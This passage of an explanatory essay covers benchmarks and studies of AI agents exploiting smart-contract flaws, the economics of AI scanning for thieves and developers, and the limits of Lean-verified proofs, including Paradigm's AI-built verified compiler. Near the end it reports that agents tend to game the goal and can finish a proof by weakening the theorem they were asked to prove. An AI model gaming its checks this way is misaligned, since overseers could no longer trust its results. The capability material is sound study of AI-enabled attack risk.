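That is a profit of $109 per flaw, or about 6% of the money spent, before paying anyone for their time. One flaw was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so missing either would have turned the profit into a loss. The $2,500 flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available in the token's markets.

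Costs were also likely to fall. The researchers found that the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole scan fell by the same proportion, to about $1,036, the profit would rise to about $2,658. This assumption is optimistic, because the drop was measured on successful exploits, while nearly all the money was spent on contracts in which the agent found nothing. A thief might save more by choosing better targets.

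Scanning is much cheaper for a developer than for a thief, who had to scan about 1,400 contracts to find one worth attacking, because the developer needs to scan only one. At $1.22 per scan, it would be careless not to run one before deployment, even though a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe.

Both new flaws were ordinary coding errors. In one contract, the developers left out a keyword that marks a function as read-only. The other contract didn't check who was entitled to collect certain fees. Finding these errors required careful reading of a lot of obscure code, but only trivial mathematics.

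### Newer models

In 2026, Anthropic repeated its test with 12 exploits reported after January 1, by which time all the models' training data had ended. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 22, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

Twelve contracts is a small sample. A model that could exploit only 78% of such contracts would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. Cheng and colleagues also calculate that the simulated proceeds have doubled every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, and write that the trend has not yet levelled off. It must soon level off on this set of contracts, because a model that has exploited all of them can improve only by taking more money from each, and each holds a limited amount.

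*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found much lower scores. It used 541 real thefts from nine blockchains to test ten combinations of models and software in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detecting flaws, 43.7% on exploiting them and 23.4% on patching them. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower on all three.

The rules explain some of the difference. For detection, agents received credit only if they named both the faulty function and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 got the function right in 50.8% of cases and the type in 56.4%. For exploiting, agents had 30 minutes, and their score was the share of the real thief's profit that they took. About a fifth of the contracts had no published source code.

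A patch had to stop the original attack and still let earlier legitimate transactions go through. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced patches that blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches left the contract working for ordinary users. The model had mostly just disabled the faulty function, which does real harm when people need that function to withdraw their money.

For the exploit task, Huang and colleagues told the agents which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had. Even with this help, GPT-5.5 succeeded 43.7% of the time, whereas EVMbench's agents succeeded 96% of the time with hints. Deployed contracts depend on the prices, balances and other contracts around them, and EVMbench's simulation leaves most of that out. So finding the flaw is the main difficulty in self-contained code, but exploiting it can be just as hard on a live blockchain.

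Anthropic's high scores are harder to reconcile with the 110 failures that Peng and colleagues recorded. The number of tries matters, because an agent with a 12% chance of success on each try would exploit 64% of contracts if it had eight independent tries at each. But at 12% per try, the chance of 110 failures in a row is less than one in a million, so there must be another reason for the difference.

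The most likely explanation for the different results is that Anthropic's agents received more help. They started with the contract's source code and balances, ample funds, and a tool that finds the best route for a trade. Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather the information and obtain the tokens themselves. A determined thief would build such tools, so their result of zero is poor evidence that contracts are safe from AI. Each team also chose its own contracts, so the kinds of contract may have differed.

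Models still score higher on some tests because they remember past thefts. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 36.3% of the flaws behind thefts before 2025 but only 20.9% of those behind later ones. Its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%, probably because writing a working attack takes more than recalling what went wrong. Huang and colleagues treat all 86 later thefts as unknown to the models, which is doubtful because OpenZeppelin puts the end of the training data for the older Opus 4.6 at May 2025. Opus 4.7 may also have seen reports of some later thefts, in which case the true drop could be larger.

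Price was a poor indicator of a model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, scored 36.6% on exploiting at $0.37 per contract, while Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45. An attacker could make 12 attempts per contract with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.7.

All these tests took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and none used the model that produced the October mathematical solutions, so they probably understate what the best current models can do with contract code.

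### What kinds of flaw they were

Huang and colleagues sorted their 541 thefts by what was wrong with the code, not by how the thief had used it:

| Type of flaw | What is wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | The contract's own sums or records are wrong | 32% |
| Price manipulation | The contract trusts a price that someone can briefly distort | 23% |
| Access control | Unauthorised people can use a privileged function | 18% |
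| Input validation | The contract doesn't check what users send it | 17% |
| Re-entrancy | Outside code can interrupt a call before it has finished | 9% |

The types overlap. An AI model made the first classification, and people who checked it corrected the function or the type in 141 cases. The shares still give a fair idea of what goes wrong. Missing checks on users and inputs caused about 35% of the thefts, slightly more than accounting errors did. Accounting errors include rounding, overflow, wrong fee formulas and broken business rules. Re-entrancy is the type of flaw behind the DAO theft.

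Agents are best at finding ordinary errors. In the EVMbench rerun, most caught missing access checks and simple re-entrancy. The hardest cases involved subtle rounding, records that became inconsistent over several steps, and rules specific to one application. Every agent missed a rounding flaw in the Abracadabra project. None found either of two flaws in how the Sequence project checked signatures, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that one of the faulty parts was secure.

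The flaws that agents miss are often those that require the most careful reasoning about quantities and states. A model that is better at proofs might find more of them, but these tests can't confirm this because they didn't compare a model's mathematical ability with its success on each type of flaw.

### Real audits and thefts

In the scan of 2,849 contracts, AI found flaws in live code. The researchers tried to warn the developers of the first contract but got no answer. While they were arranging a rescue with the security group SEAL, an anonymous hacker recovered the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second contract. Four days after the agent found the flaw in that contract, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

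Some auditors now use agents too. Paradigm has turned the EVMbench software into an auditing agent that anyone can try, and Yukseloglu expects agents to do a growing share of audits. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents for a first pass, then having people look for flaws specific to the application and discard false alarms. BlockSec would benefit from that division of labour, but the detection scores support it, since even the best agent in Peng and colleagues' rerun missed more than half of the flaws.

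Thefts are harder to document. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks in which somebody reported or credibly suspected the use of AI, had 289 entries by November 17, 2026. It rates AI's role as confirmed in 146 of them. In 25, the AI carried out the attack on its own. The list covers every kind of cyberattack, and its early cryptocurrency entries include AI-generated phishing pages and a dating scam with faked video. Those attacks deceived people rather than exploiting flaws in contracts.

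If an AI carried out a contract theft, its role could easily go unnoticed. The blockchain records every transaction the thief sends, but not who or what wrote it. Investigators would need other evidence, such as an AI company's records or the thief's instructions to the model. The public record doesn't show whether the attacker who took the $1,000 in fees found the flaw by hand or with an agent like the researchers'.

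## What machine-checked proofs guarantee and what they miss

An agent that searches a contract and finds no flaw may have missed one. A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try, and a computer can check it even if no one trusts its author. But the proof establishes only its exact statement.

### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof. Here is the sum behind Alice's transfer, in which moving a units from one balance to another leaves the total unchanged:

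`theorem total (x y a : Int) : (x - a) + (y + a) = x + y := by ring`

Everything before ":=" is the statement, which is that the two sides are equal for any integers x, y and a. The rest is the proof, here an instruction to run "ring", a program that does routine algebra. "Ring" writes out a full proof in tiny steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed list of rules, such as "if A is true and A implies B, then B is true". If a single step breaks the rules, Lean rejects the theorem.

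Only Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, has to be correct. The person or AI model that wrote the proof can be careless or even dishonest, because a faulty proof won't pass. This makes Lean well suited to AI models, whose false arguments can be convincing.

An author can get around the kernel in a few ways. If they write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. They can also add an axiom, which Lean takes as true without proof, or use the command native_decide, which accepts a compiled program's answer and so also relies on Lean's compiler. The ten main files of OpenAI's August release contain none of these, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. They use only Lean's three standard axioms, and anyone can recheck them with an independent kernel.

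However, the kernel can't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. If "Int" in the example becomes "Nat", the theorem covers only whole numbers from zero up, for which Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. With x = 3, y = 0 and a = 5, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5 and the right side is 3. The theorem is false, so Lean rejects the proof and the author notices.

A mistake that leaves a formal statement true but changes its meaning is more dangerous than one that makes it false. noze calls the result "a theorem that is true and off target". Suppose a specification requires Alice's new balance to be her old balance minus the amount sent, but uses numbers that can't go below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A contract that let her send 5 tokens when she had 3, and left her with 0, would satisfy it. Current versions of Solidity would stop the transaction at that subtraction, while old ones would wrap around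 to an enormous number.

### The October proofs

Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results, about 156 of 372, had a complete Lean proof. In November the Xena Project, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, put the share at about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325 of 722. Both figures may be right, because some problems have more manuscripts than others, and OpenAI may have added proofs in the meantime. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, gave the share as "about a third" on November 11, without a counting method. By any of these counts, most of the release depended on ordinary written arguments.

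One wrong symbol can invalidate a written proof. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Suppose a proof needs some quantity to be at least 5, and the author calculates it as 4 + 2 = 6. If the 2 should have been subtracted, the quantity is only 2 and the conclusion no longer follows, so Lean would reject that step.

By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Including the three withdrawals, there were 17 known problems among 722 manuscripts, or about 2%. The true share is probably higher, since few people can have read many of the manuscripts in four days. Errors also go unnoticed for years in human mathematics. When the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean this autumn, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all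 minor and correctable.

Even a complete Lean proof may cover less than the paper it comes with. One October manuscript disproves a conjecture by Irving Kaplansky about number systems built from groups, where the order of multiplication can matter. Kaplansky conjectured that if ab = 1 in such a system, then ba = 1, as with ordinary numbers. OpenAI's model constructed a system in which ab = 1 but ba ≠ 1. By an older theorem of Elek and Szabó, the group in this example must also be "non-sofic", which roughly means that finite groups of permutations can't approximate it. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the release, the Lean statement doesn't include this second conclusion, so anyone who needs it has to trust the older theorem as well.

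The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model constructed a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space. The six manuscripts make the broader claim that there are infinitely many.

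A formal statement is easiest to check when it is short. The formal statement of the October theorem on the zeta function is nine lines long, while the written proof is 199 pages. The statement also uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a misleading formulation. But they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. For the August results, OpenAI used the same model to find the arguments and put them into Lean. If the model misread a problem, both versions could contain the mistake.

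### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of those August results disproves a conjecture that the mathematician Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. From any group, mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra, and different groups often give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens for a certain class of infinite groups, called ICC groups with property (T).

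OpenAI's counterexample uses carrying in binary addition. The four numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group when digits are carried, so that 01 + 01 = 10, and another when every carry is dropped, so that 01 + 01 = 00. The groups are different because only in the second does every number added to itself give 00. Yet they have the same algebra, because the algebra of small groups like these depends only on the number of elements.

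*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains that OpenAI's model built infinite groups around a difference between two basic groups. One contains elements that return to the start only after four repetitions, and the other contains none. The hard part was making the algebras match while meeting Connes's conditions. A Lean version has to define all of these notions, and an error in any definition could mean that the proved theorem is true but about something else.

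J. L. Nielsen, a physics graduate student, argued in a paper that the disproof was invalid. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the paper's abstract on the social network Mathstodon. The abstract describes tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and finding two independent failures. Nielsen also wrote both objections in Lean, and they compiled without a "sorry".

Both sides had Lean code that compiled. Unless Lean is inconsistent, it can't accept proofs of both a statement and its negation, so at least one side must have proved something other than what it thought. Rerunning the code can't reveal which, so someone has to read the definitions or answer the original question another way.

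Zhou had a preliminary proof by July 27, five days before OpenAI's announcement, with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou's two groups differ in another way from OpenAI's. Zhou checked the whole argument and ran parts of it through Lean. A third pair of groups appears in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website. MathWorld, an online reference work, lists the conjecture as disproved.

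Nielsen's conclusion that the conjecture "remains open" is therefore wrong, even if OpenAI's formal version contained a mistake. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly. The Lean formalization of Zhou's proof is also incomplete. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, lists only a "conditional" version, which normally means that the proof assumes some earlier results.

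Nielsen also disputed Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day it came out. The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof, but Nielsen persisted, according to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, but the hypothesis is short, and Mathlib had contained a formal statement of it for years. It is a good safeguard to use a statement that other people wrote before anyone had a proof, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

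### A specification for a transfer

The developer of a new contract usually has no such statement to start from and must write one. Let b(x) be the balance of account x before a transfer and b′(x) its balance afterwards. A short specification could have two rules:

1. The sum of b′(x) over all accounts equals the sum of b(x).
2. For every account x other than the sender, b′(x) ≥ b(x).

In words, the total supply stays the same and only the sender's balance can fall. Suppose Alice has 50 tokens, Bob has 30 and Carol has 20, and Alice asks the contract to send 10 to Bob. The table shows the balances that different versions of the code would leave.

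| What the code does | Alice | Bob | Carol | Against the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 10 from Alice to Bob | 40 | 40 | 20 | Passes |
| Pays Bob without charging Alice | 50 | 40 | 20 | Breaks rule 1 |
| Charges Carol instead of Alice | 50 | 40 | 10 | Breaks rule 2 |
| Does nothing | 50 | 30 | 20 | Passes |
| Pays Carol instead of Bob | 40 | 30 | 30 | Passes |
| Moves all of Alice's tokens to Bob | 0 | 80 | 20 | Passes |

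A proof that the code meets both rules guarantees that no transfer, whatever the accounts and amount, can create tokens or take them from an account not involved in the transfer. Attempting this proof would have exposed the earlier toy token's bug, which let an account increase its balance by sending tokens to itself. But three of the five faulty versions in the table also meet both rules.

An obvious improvement is to specify the exact change in every account's balance. This excludes all five faulty versions, but no code could satisfy the specification when Alice sends tokens to herself, since her balance can't both fall and rise by the same amount. The proof would fail, and the developer would have to decide what should happen in that case. Trying to prove something can therefore reveal a forgotten case even when the code is fine.

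Developers can look for gaps in a specification by breaking the code on purpose, as in the table, and checking whether the broken code still passes. Like any test, this finds only the gaps that somebody thinks to look for.

### Errors the specification can't see

Even exact rules about balances don't restrict who can order a transfer. Many tokens let an approved third party, such as an exchange, move tokens for their owner. If the developer forgot to check the approval, a thief could transfer Alice's tokens to Bob's account. Her balance would fall and Bob's would rise by the correct amount, so every rule so far would hold. The specification also needs a rule that an account's balance can fall only if its owner signed or approved the transfer. Many of the thefts that Huang and colleagues classified came from missing checks like this.

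That rule is easy to write once somebody thinks of it, but rules that depend on prices are harder. Suppose a lending contract is meant to let people borrow up to half the value of their collateral, and a proof shows that no new loan exceeds half the collateral multiplied by the reported price. A user deposits 100 tokens worth $1 each. If the reported price is briefly $10, the contract will lend up to $500 against collateral worth $100, and the proof will still be valid.

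The contract has access only to the reported price, not the true one. Its developer can make it use an average over several hours and prove a limit on how far a brief jump can move that average. This protects the contract, but the proof can't show that the average is accurate.

A proof about a contract's source code also doesn't rule out faults introduced by the compiler. Developers write in Solidity, and the compiler translates it into the simpler EVM instructions that validators run. In July 2023, a compiler bug led to the theft of more than $50 million, according to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*.

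That compiler was for Vyper, another language for contracts. The developers had put a lock against re-entrancy in their source code, but the compiled program didn't enforce it properly. Even a flawless proof that the source code was safe could have failed to prevent the theft. Some verification tools avoid this problem by analysing the compiled instructions, but those instructions are harder for people to read and write specifications for.

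### Paradigm's verified compiler

Paradigm, which helped build EVMbench, is developing Solidus, a Solidity compiler written in Lean with a proof that its translations are correct. Solidity code can be compiled in two stages, first into a simpler language called Yul and then into EVM instructions. So far Paradigm has built and verified the second stage. The proof shows that every compiled program gives the same outputs as the original Yul program for all inputs, leaving aside details such as gas and memory layout.

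Contracts call other contracts, so the proof also has to account for code that nobody has seen. AI agents spent days trying to prove that the two programs would match in every state the outside world could be in. The people running the project then suggested a stronger claim, which turned out to be easier to prove: the programs match however the outside world works, as long as the same call always gets the same answer.

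AI wrote all of the code, and nobody at Paradigm read any of it. GPT-5.6 did most of the work through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-writing system, handled some of the hardest proofs, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the last steps. Codex ran for more than 1,700 hours, which would cost about $150,000 at public prices.

People still decided what to prove. The exact theorem changed during the work, and someone had to judge which changes were acceptable and which would defeat the purpose. Paradigm found that agents tend to drift from the goal or game it when they make these judgments themselves. An agent that is allowed to edit the specification can always finish the proof by making the theorem easier.

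Anyone who used Solidus would still have to trust several things:

- Lean's kernel, which checked the proof, and Lean's own compiler, which turns Solidus into a program that can run.
- The formal descriptions of Yul and the EVM, which Paradigm adapted from those of the engineering company Nethermind. If a description differs from what validators' computers really do, the theorem is about the wrong machine.
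- The translation from Solidity to Yul. Solidus doesn't have this stage yet, so a developer would need the ordinary compiler for it.

The missing stage is also harder to specify because Solidity has no formal definition apart from the behaviour of its ordinary compiler. Where that compiler has a bug, it is unclear what a correct translation would be. Paradigm has written a proposed definition of version 0.8.35 and expects it to contain many undetected errors. In an open contest, people earn points for finding programs on which the definition and the ordinary compiler disagree. The contest will improve the definition but can't rule out remaining disagreements.

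The theorem guarantees only that the programs Solidus produces are correct. Solidus may fail to compile a valid program, and Paradigm uses tests to check for that. The code Solidus produces is almost three times as long as the ordinary compiler's, which makes contracts more expensive to deploy. Paradigm describes Solidus as "pre-alpha" and not ready for production.

### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

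Even so, $150,000 is about 0.3% of the $50 million lost in July 2023, and every contract that uses a verified compiler benefits from the same proof. Formalizing proofs is also getting faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. As recently as May, Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks was full of errors. There is therefore good evidence that AI makes formal proofs affordable, though most of it comes from the last few months.

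Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually easy case, however. Its statement, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n above 2, fits on one line, so any mathematician can see whether the Lean version matches. The specification of a lending application has to cover interest, collateral, late repayment, prices and upgrades, and its developers may disagree about some of these rules. AI can suggest rules and find contradictions between them, but somebody still has to decide what the users are entitled to.

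Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have doubted formal proofs about programs for nearly fifty years. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem is credible only after people have read, criticised and used it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. They call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics because so many unreadable proofs use up experts' limited attention. Their objections to such proofs concern specification, regress (how anyone knows that the checker is right) and utility.

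Their point about specifications applies fully to contracts. The regress is less worrying, because several independent kernels can check the same proof, and a thief would gain only if a kernel's mistake happened to hide an exploitable flaw in a particular contract. Contracts differ most from mathematics in the utility of a proof. Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that a Lean proof of one August result gave him no understanding of the argument. That is a serious shortcoming for a mathematician, but a wallet owner doesn't need to understand the proof, provided somebody competent has understood the specification.

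Proofs are therefore most worthwhile where the specification is short and many people depend on the code. Standard tokens qualify because thousands of contracts can share one specification and one proof. The software that checks signatures, which Drake wants developers to verify, also qualifies, and each standard signature scheme already has a precise published definition to verify it against. Such a proof could show that the software accepts exactly the signatures the definition allows, but not that they are hard to forge, which still depends on a hardness assumption.
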